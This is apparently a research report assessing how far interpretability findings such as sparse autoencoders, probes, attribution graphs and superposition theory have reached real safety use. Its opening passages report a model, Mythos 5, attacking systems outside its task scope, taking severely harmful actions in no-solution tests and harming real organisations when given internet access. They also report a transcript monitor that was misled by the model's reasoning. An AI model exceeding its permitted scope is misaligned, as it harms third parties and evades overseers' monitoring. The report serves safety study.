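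The investigators learned more by rerunning the models. They showed each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators also reminded the model to attack only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. These experiments are good evidence that the model's earlier actions biased its judgement, and they didn't require access to activations.

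Anthropic says that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. The same investigation shows the risk of relying on them. One of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nobody would be harmed. When the investigators removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half.

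Anthropic made several changes after the incidents, including closer monitoring, more secure test environments and stricter requirements for outside partners. The interpretability results don't seem to have determined these changes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, when the in-depth analysis was still under way, and the investigators never found a single root cause. Nothing in the pre-release audit had indicated misconduct this serious, so the company also added a test with an exercise that has no permitted solution. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

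In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Lindsey says the interpretability team has invested significantly in both assessments, since such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

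### Classifying the five findings

| Finding | Origin | Highest level | Lineage | Compared with a simpler or standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on language models (2023) | Exploratory | 2 | Direct | In the auditing game, no better than searching the right training data |
| Attribution graphs (2025) | Exploratory | 2 | Direct | Open |
| Misaligned-persona features (2025) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | Open |
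| Activation oracles (2025) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | Open |
| NLAs (2026) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | Better than other tools without training data; no help when a search could find the planted documents |

SAEs reach level 2 through the audit of Mythos Preview and the earlier steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and attribution graphs reach it through the case of the rigged tool. These ratings count a pre-release audit as part of the decision to release a model. If level 2 required evidence that the finding changed something, both would drop to level 1. The case for level 2 is stronger for NLAs because they led researchers to the faulty training data.

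NLAs may already belong at level 3. Lindsey reports that Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The rating would rise if Anthropic confirmed that these tools are NLAs or descend from them.

The origin of attribution graphs could defensibly also be classed as "mixed", because their inventors mainly wanted to understand how a model computes its answers but also studied the model from the auditing game. NLAs count as goal-directed because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named a safety problem, detecting what models leave unsaid, and tested their method on it. They discuss activation oracles as related work but do not say that NLAs build on them, so the oracles get no indirect credit for what NLAs have done.

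## Findings whose safety use is indirect or absent

Seven of the 24 findings became famous without an obvious connection to monitors, steering, unlearning or audits. None has reached a live safety product, and only one, superposition, has a documented link to a pre-release model audit. Leaving out the other six would make interpretability look more useful than it has been.

### Pictures, concepts and curves

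To make a picture by feature visualisation, researchers start with an image x of random noise, measure the activation a of a chosen neuron in an image network, and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises it:

x → x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η is a small step size. In 2017, Chris Olah and two colleagues used this method to show edges in a network's early layers, then textures, then parts of objects such as dogs' snouts. People admired the pictures because they made a large network look orderly.

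The best case for a safety use of synthetic pictures came in 2021, when Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI used them to study CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Some of CLIP's neurons responded both to photographs of a thing and to its written name. The team showed that a paper label reading "iPod" could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. That counts as a research demonstration, although someone could have found the weakness without the pictures by testing labelled objects. Ordinary photographs also show more clearly what a neuron responds to. In an experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a neuron's response correctly 82 per cent of the time from synthetic pictures and 92 per cent of the time from photographs that strongly activated it.

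TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests whether a classifier relies on a concept that a person chooses. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, the researchers find the direction v that separates the activations of striped images from those of random ones. They then calculate, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step along v would raise the zebra score s:

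TCAV score = share of zebra photographs for which ∂s/∂h · v > 0.

If the step helps in 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9. Much of the method's appeal was that doctors and other people without training in machine learning could use it. In a small model audit, years before anyone audited chatbots, Kim's team tried it on a network that grades eye damage from diabetes and found that the network relied, for mild cases, on a sign that doctors associate with a later stage.

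The 2020 research on curve circuits is more purely scientific. Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. They worked out from the weights how these neurons combine simpler line and curve detectors, then built replacements by setting the weights by hand. The replacements behaved much like the originals, which is unusually strong evidence that the explanation was right.

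No safety tool detects curves, so the best case for the curve studies' use in safety concerns standards of evidence. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to find features in a small language model. They wanted to be able to say when a feature is active across varied data. They describe this standard as closely related to criteria from the curve studies, but don't say that they built on those criteria.

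### Copying, names and clock arithmetic

Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a story mentions "Inspector Valdez" and later reaches "Inspector" again, induction heads make "Valdez" more likely. The mechanism needs two attention heads. The first, in an earlier layer, adds information about the previous token to each token's activation, so the activation for "Valdez" shows that "Inspector" came before it. At the second "Inspector", the other head finds the token with that information and copies it.

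In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. This simple mechanism seemed to explain a good part of that general ability, although the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The best argument for its relevance to safety is that it may help explain why models continue the pattern when a jailbreak fills a prompt with hundreds of examples of a chatbot answering harmful questions. However, none of the monitors or other defences in this audit uses induction heads.

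The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It impressed people because it was found in an ordinary language model. Some of its attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others reduce attention to that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Kevin Wang and colleagues also found backup heads that took over when the usual ones were disabled. This matters for anyone trying to remove a behaviour, because switching off the parts that seem responsible may not be enough.

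Its most lasting contribution may be a way of scoring circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, say that they follow Wang's team and a later group in measuring

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none),

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. The three values come from running the circuit alone, the whole model, and a version with every part set to its average activation. If they are 3.6, 4 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula for the model without the circuit, and should be close to zero. Arora and colleagues hope that circuits will help people to oversee AI systems, but they tested theirs on grammar and geography.

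The modular-addition circuit is probably the most elegant of the seven. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers modulo n, as on a clock with n hours. For inputs a and b, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

for a few whole numbers k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 9 + 5 gives cos(2π) = 1 for the answer 2 and cos(11π/6), about 0.87, for the answer 3. Adding terms with different values of k separates the right answer from its neighbours more clearly.

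The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Nanda's team tracked the circuit and could see it forming before test results improved. A similar measurement might one day warn developers that a dangerous ability is developing in a large model. But the team had to know the network's algorithm before they could track it, and other researchers soon found that slightly different networks learned a different algorithm for the same arithmetic task.

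All three circuits perform tasks that take a single step, while the models that worry safety researchers work for hours with tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both reported on how this happened. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability in either report.

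### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Superposition has a much better claim to a later use. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of invented features x into a shorter list of numbers h and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here W is a matrix, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

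The smallest case stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the recovered values, (0.8, 0), are exact. If both are present, at strengths 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the recovered values, (0.3, 0), are badly wrong. Storing two features in one number therefore works as long as they rarely occur together.

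Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, at a random strength between 0 and 1. With b set to zero, the average squared errors are

- p/3 if the network stores one feature and ignores the other
- p²/3 if it stores both in the same number.

At p = 0.1, storing both cuts the error to a tenth. At p = 1, it brings no benefit.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks that had five features to represent but room for only two. When all five were usually present, a network kept only the two most important, but when they were rare, it packed in more. This packing, called superposition, had been a guess about why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. They gave a clear example of it in networks whose true features they knew, though they thought it very unclear how far the result applied to real networks.

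"Toy Models of Superposition" also described a safety motive. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. Superposition is an obstacle because features no longer match individual neurons. But the paper didn't test any method on a safety problem, so the audit classes the finding's origin as exploratory.

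The paper proposed training models without superposition, finding the hidden features afterwards with a learned dictionary, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues report that they explored all three approaches before settling on SAEs. They recorded 8 billion activations from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Their account of choosing SAEs meets the audit's requirement for an indirect link. Because Anthropic later used SAEs in its audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, superposition reaches level 2.

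### Did the tool need the theory?

SAEs could have appeared without a theory of superposition. Elhage and colleagues described finding the hidden features as a fairly standard dictionary-learning problem that others had already explored. Training an SAE also doesn't depend on the theory being true, because it rewards only accurate copies of a model's activations that use few active features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

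Still, the theory gave people a reason to build SAEs and suggested how to design them. If a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, the dictionary should be larger than the layer, and only a few of its entries should be active at once. Bricken and colleagues mention other researchers who independently turned to SAEs in response to *Toy Models*. The theory probably led researchers to develop SAEs sooner and to put far more effort into them.

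It was less successful as a prediction. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this using the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. The usual training loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct next word).

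- If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain in that context and has to guess among three words in the others. The loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours mixed neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three more ways neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition. For example, features might lie at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons.

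People's ability to make sense of SAE features doesn't confirm the theory either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites cases where SAEs, probes and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title compares these failures to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions.

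### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

The most direct test of an SAE is whether its features make a better detector than the raw activations. A plain probe applies weights to all the numbers in an activation, while an SAE probe applies them to the strengths of a few features. Researchers had reason to expect the SAE probe to do better, because a probe with thousands of inputs can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses a handful of meaningful features should have fewer chances to do so.

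In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, and tested them on kinds of jailbreak not in the training data. Plain linear probes were almost perfect. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks, where the SAE should have had an advantage.

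Part of the problem is that the SAE's copy of an activation leaves out information. In the three-number example from the start of this report, an SAE copied the activation (2, 1, 1) as (1.2, 1, 1.6). Along the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6), the original has a value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, but the copy has 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0. A probe that depends on this direction would work on the original but fail on the copy. Smith and colleagues found that even plain probes did worse on new jailbreaks when given the SAE's copies instead of the original activations.

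Google DeepMind's team then gave SAE research a lower priority. For much of 2024, the team had judged SAEs by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this approach a tactical mistake, and says the team learned little in six months of this work about whether SAEs were useful. The team still valued SAEs for making discoveries, but no longer thought they justified the field's investment.

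One task could be unrepresentative, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no property to detect. It focused on conditions where SAEs ought to help: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of the simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

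SAEs also seemed promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, until the researchers found simple methods that did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. The finding is more credible because they had wanted SAEs to do better.

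The main counterexample comes from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Nguyen and colleagues trained detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. SAE probes handled this change much better than other probes. They were also about as accurate as having a language model judge each message and 15 to 500 times cheaper, though probes in general are cheaper than language model judges.

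This is a success in a commercial product, but Goodfire sells such tools, and it is one task against 113. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes on a podcast with two Goodfire staff, lists personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Rakuten's filter protects users' privacy and doesn't watch for harmful behaviour, so it isn't a monitor under the audit's definition. A reader with a broader definition could raise SAEs, and superposition with them, to level 3.

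### Were neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. In Cammarata's view, researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata and Olah had found. In InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to pass its signal to several dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example.

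InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to have almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. In a version with an improved design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that the superposition theory would suggest.

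The essay's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

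What counts as one job for a neuron is partly a matter of judgement. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata sees this as a natural extension from one idea to related ones, and admits that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts.

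In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported firmer measurements of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. In a fairly easy test, where the alternative was random text, an AI judge with a short description of a neuron could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with a simulation based on its description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

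Arora and colleagues had already found independent support for using neurons. On a grammar test with Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" almost perfectly, so neuron circuits were about as compact as SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, where the neurons' signals are already mixed. Using the neurons' activations before mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference in size.

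### Replies to the essay

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Anyone trying to explain a large model's output would therefore have more neurons to read, however clear each one was. The study also found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of active neurons, not 7.8 per cent, once it includes a sub-network that processes every token. It has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

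testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

Other researchers partly agree with Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the apostle. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

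Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests as a compromise that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream carries information between all the layers, so it needs more compression, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Elhage and colleagues had noted that an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role, whereas the residual stream has no such natural units. One could rotate all its directions and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

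If Linsefors is right, SAEs may still be the right kind of tool for the residual stream, where auditors usually take their activations. Even if Cammarata is entirely right, Bricken and colleagues still built on the superposition work and Anthropic still used SAEs in its audits, so the indirect link to safety would remain. But the case would then be weak evidence that safety tools come from understanding networks correctly, and some of the years of work on SAEs would look unnecessary.

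Neurons used directly, with no extra training, may be another alternative to SAEs. In Part 2 of Shone and Dunlap's study, steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than plain probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, so probes remain the benchmark for that task.

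### Classifying the seven findings

| Finding | Origin | Highest level | Lineage | Compared with a simpler or standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (2017) | Exploratory | 1 | Direct | Less helpful than photographs for predicting a neuron's response |
| TCAV (2017) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | Open |
| Curve circuits (2020) | Exploratory | 0 | None | Not applicable |
| Superposition in toy models (2022) | Exploratory | 2 | Indirect | Through SAEs: usually no better than plain probes at detecting a known concept |
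| Induction heads (2022) | Exploratory | 0 | None | Not applicable |
| Indirect-object circuit (2022) | Exploratory | 0 | None | Not applicable |
| Modular-addition circuit (2023) | Exploratory | 0 | None | Not applicable |

TCAV counts as goal-directed because Kim's team set out to help people check what a classifier relies on, and tested the method on a medical network. The levels given to TCAV and feature visualisation assume that audits of image networks count as safety research. Readers who count only research on language models would put both at level 0.

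Superposition would drop to level 0 if indirect credit didn't count. Curve circuits would rise to level 2 if an acknowledged similarity counted as a link, because Bricken and colleagues judged features from an SAE by a standard similar to the one used for curve circuits, and Anthropic later used SAEs in audits.

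## Whether a finding's origin predicted its use

Exploratory and goal-directed findings came into use at almost the same rate. Four of the ten exploratory findings (40 per cent) and five of the 13 goal-directed ones (38 per cent) reached level 2 or 3, which counts as "in use" here. The last column of the table counts calendar years from publication to the first documented use at either level.

| Finding | Origin | Level | Lineage | Years to first use |
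|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden layers (2016) | Exploratory | 3 | Direct | 9 |
| Feature visualisation (2017) | Exploratory | 1 | Direct | – |
| Curve circuits (2020) | Exploratory | 0 | None | – |
| Causal tracing with ROME (2022) | Exploratory | 1 | Indirect | – |
| Superposition in toy models (2022) | Exploratory | 2 | Indirect | 3 |
| Induction heads (2022) | Exploratory | 0 | None | – |
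| Indirect-object circuit (2022) | Exploratory | 0 | None | – |
| Modular-addition circuit (2023) | Exploratory | 0 | None | – |
| SAEs on language models (2023) | Exploratory | 2 | Direct | 2 |
| Attribution graphs (2025) | Exploratory | 2 | Direct | 1 |
| TCAV (2017) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| Label-free truth probes (2022) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| Activation addition (2023) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | 2 |
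| Representation engineering (2023) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | 1 |
| Circuit breakers (2024) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | 0 |
| RMU (2024) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| Unlearning through SAE features (2024) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| Probes for deception and sleeper agents (2024–25) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| Probes for high-stakes conversations (2025) | Goal-directed | 3 | Indirect | 1 |
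| Persona vectors (2025) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| Misaligned-persona features (2025) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| Activation oracles (2025) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | – |
| NLAs (2026) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | 0 |
| Assistant axis (2026) | Mixed | 1 | Direct | – |

Under the stricter threshold, which counts only level 3, one of the ten exploratory findings and one of the 13 goal-directed findings qualify. The assistant axis has a mixed origin, so it is in neither group.

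Level 1 would be a misleading threshold because the audit's rules guarantee that every goal-directed finding reaches it. A paper counts as goal-directed only if it tested its method on the problem it named, and such a test is already a research demonstration, which is enough for Level 1. All 13 goal-directed findings therefore reach it, compared with six of the ten exploratory ones.

### Fisher's exact test

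Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as unusual as the one observed. Imagine writing the 23 exploratory and goal-directed findings on cards, marking the nine that are in use, shuffling the cards and dealing ten into an "exploratory" pile. The probability that this pile contains exactly k marked cards is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(13, 9 − k) / C(23, 9),

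where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the observed k = 4, this is 210 × 1,287 / 817,190, or about 0.33. The two-sided p-value is the sum of P(k) over every outcome that is no more likely than the observed one. Four marked cards happens to be the most likely outcome of all, so every outcome counts and p = 1. The same is true at level 3.

A sample this small can miss even a large effect, so a p-value of 1 doesn't prove that origin makes no difference. In a hypothetical sample where 5 of 20 exploratory findings and 6 of 12 goal-directed ones were in use, the goal-directed rate would be twice as high, but p would be about 0.25. This means that randomly shuffling the origin labels would produce a split at least this unusual about a quarter of the time. With three times as many findings and the same percentages, p would fall below 0.05, the usual cut-off.

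The sample has only 23 findings. Four of the ten exploratory findings are in use, so p would fall below 0.05 only if at least 11 of the 13 goal-directed findings were in use, or none were. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points in favour of goal-directed findings to 42 points in favour of exploratory ones. The data therefore rule out only a very large advantage for either kind, and even that conclusion applies only to this list of findings, which were chosen for their prominence. The test also treats the findings as independent, although superposition's level of use comes entirely from SAEs.

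### Recounting the disputed cases

Several of the judgements behind the table could reasonably have gone the other way.

| Change to the rules or judgements | Exploratory in use | Goal-directed in use | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 | 5 of 13 | 1.00 |
| Only direct links count | 3 of 10 | 4 of 13 | 1.00 |
| Three doubtful origins become mixed | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 1.00 |
| The maze study joins the list and takes the credit for activation addition | 5 of 11 | 4 of 13 | 0.68 |
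| A citation or an acknowledged similarity counts as a link | 7 of 10 | 6 of 13 | 0.40 |
| Level 2 requires evidence that the use changed something | 1 of 10 | 4 of 13 | 0.34 |
| Disputed levels all favour goal-directed findings | 1 of 10 | 5 of 13 | 0.18 |
| Disputed levels all favour exploratory findings | 5 of 10 | 2 of 13 | 0.17 |

The original count already credits each finding with what its documented descendants achieved. This raises one finding of each origin, superposition and the high-stakes probes, to level 2 or above, so removing the credit hardly changes the comparison. Three findings have doubtful origins: causal tracing, attribution graphs and representation engineering.

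Exploratory research does better when earlier findings get more credit for the work they led to. If the maze study that led to activation addition were added to the list as an exploratory finding and given the credit, exploratory findings would lead by 45 per cent to 31. The lead would grow if a citation alone were enough for credit, because induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, both cited in the paper on representation engineering, would rise to level 2.

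Requiring evidence of an effect has the opposite result. SAEs, attribution graphs and activation addition all contributed to audits, but there is no documented case of any of them changing a model or delaying a release, so they would drop to level 1, and superposition would drop with SAEs. The remaining goal-directed findings did have an effect. Circuit breakers and representation engineering changed the model that Gray Swan launched, the high-stakes probes influenced Google's live monitors, and NLAs led Anthropic to faulty training data.

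The last two rows each set the disputed levels in the way that most favours one side. The first requires exploratory findings to show an effect but exempts activation addition. The second raises curve circuits to level 2, lowers the high-stakes probes to level 1 and treats Gray Swan's Cygnet as a demonstration. Neither set of rules is reasonable, but even under these p doesn't fall below 0.17. Which side scores higher depends on the judgements, and the difference is never large enough to rule out chance.

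The Level 3 counts are just as sensitive to such assumptions. If Cygnet counts as a deployed product, and if the text-producing tools behind Anthropic's new monitors are NLAs, four of the 13 goal-directed findings reach Level 3. If Rakuten's filter for personal data also counts as a monitor, SAEs and superposition join the probes at that level, bringing the exploratory total to three of ten.

### Does age explain it?

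Two of the nine findings on this list published before 2023 are in use, compared with seven of the 15 published since then (p = 0.39), even though older findings have had more time to reach a product. Companies had little reason to monitor or audit chatbots before chatbots were capable and popular, so a finding from 2017 had no potential users in its first years.

Age may also hide a difference between origins. Seven of the ten exploratory findings are from before 2023, compared with only two of the 13 goal-directed ones. Among these older findings, two of the seven exploratory ones are in use and neither of the goal-directed ones is. Among the newer findings, two of the three exploratory ones and five of the 11 goal-directed ones are in use. Exploratory findings therefore have a higher rate of use in both periods, but goal-directed findings would have the higher rate in the newer period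 if just one of the two newer exploratory findings in use were judged not to be.

The exploratory findings that reached use took one, two, three and nine years, and the goal-directed ones took between zero and two. These delays exaggerate the difference, since a finding from 2024 can't yet have taken nine years. But the result still depends partly on when the audit ends, as it did with Project Hindsight and TRACES. An audit that stopped at the end of 2024 would have found none of nine exploratory findings in use, and two of eight goal-directed ones. Most of the exploratory findings that reached use did so in the following 14 months or so.

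### Simplicity, access and real problems

The other three rivals don't clearly predict use on this list either.

| Possible predictor | In use, where it applies | In use, where it doesn't | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 4 of 9 | 5 of 15 | 0.68 |
| An author at or working with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | 4 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 |
| The problem had already appeared in real models | 5 of 11 | 4 of 13 | 0.68 |

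A method counts as simple here if it needs only a direction or a small classifier computed from activations. The nine simple methods are the four kinds of probe, activation addition, representation engineering, persona vectors, the assistant axis and TCAV. Simplicity seems to matter more at level 3, where both findings are simple methods. However, the difference between two of the nine simple methods and none of the 15 other findings has a p-value of 0.13.

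There is a practical reason to expect this pattern. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that every extra layer of complexity brings more settings to choose, more code and more places for bugs, and that the burden is worst in products. It says, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found something similar when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use explanation methods in their work. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. About 53 per cent mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 47 per cent popularity, and only 29 per cent rigorous research backing.

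Access to frontier models didn't give researchers an obvious advantage in producing findings that were later used. Half of the findings from outside the three companies are in use, compared with 29 per cent of those from people who worked at or with them. The companies' share is lower partly because their findings include older work on image networks and several results from 2025. Access matters much more for applying findings. Anthropic or Google made the first documented use of seven of the nine findings in use, and Gray Swan made the first documented use of the other two.

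Putting a probe into a product also takes people. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 named members of a separate Google group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, for adding probes to the production versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, Hoagy Cunningham, lead author on another early paper on SAEs for language models, led the methodology for the probes that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Researchers can therefore carry skills from exploratory work into a product even when the tool they build there has no SAE in it, but the table doesn't count this contribution.

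Access can also help exploration. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes part of the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic to being among the first to study the internals of new frontier models, and to having private data such as training transcripts. Researchers who follow their curiosity are more likely to find something important when so little has been explored.

The last predictor is whether the paper named a problem that had already appeared in models not deliberately trained to show it, such as jailbreaks or flattery. This overlaps heavily with having a goal, so it is more informative to compare only the goal-directed findings. Ten of them addressed such a problem, and five of those ten are in use. The other three (the deception and sleeper-agent probes, the misaligned-persona features and the activation oracles) addressed no such problem, and none of them is in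 use. One would expect this pattern if real problems create demand, but with only 13 findings, p is 0.23.

Another possible explanation for activation oracles is that they don't work well enough yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which such tools gave automated auditors no clear benefit.

The history of steering is better evidence than the counts that demand affects whether a finding gets used. Researchers had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently in them, but according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they saw only minor signs of this before 2025. Activation addition, a steering technique, had been available since 2023, and Anthropic used it on this problem once Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its tests hard to trust. Lindsey likewise says the Anthropic team changed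 its priorities partly because of the growing need to investigate real misbehaviour. A finding can look useless for a long time before anyone needs it, whatever the researchers intended.

### How interpretability influenced language research

A much larger study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), measured the influence of interpretability on other research. It started from all the papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. It then added the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, for a network of 185,384 publications. Conference records showed which of the original papers belonged to the track for interpretability and analysis, and a classifier sorted the rest by title and abstract. The classifier was 78 and 88 per cent accurate on two sets of papers with known labels.

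Because a few famous papers can dominate a citation total, Mosbach and colleagues calculated the probability that a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. In the comparison with machine translation papers from 2023, the probability was 57.1 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the track. The papers were also unusually central, meaning that they often lay on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers, and only papers on large language models were more central.

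The team also surveyed 138 people, 61 per cent of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of these outsiders, 60 per cent said interpretability gave them ideas for research, and 65 per cent said it had changed how they thought about what models can do. Only nine of the 138 said it didn't affect their work. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they knew more of the average papers, not just the famous ones.

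Because a citation can mean very little, Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from other fields that were, by the database's own measure, strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed a new method, which is good evidence against the complaint that interpretability research never leads to anything practical. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Survey respondents were least convinced that interpretability matters for engineering large language models, and 31 per cent said it wasn't important there.

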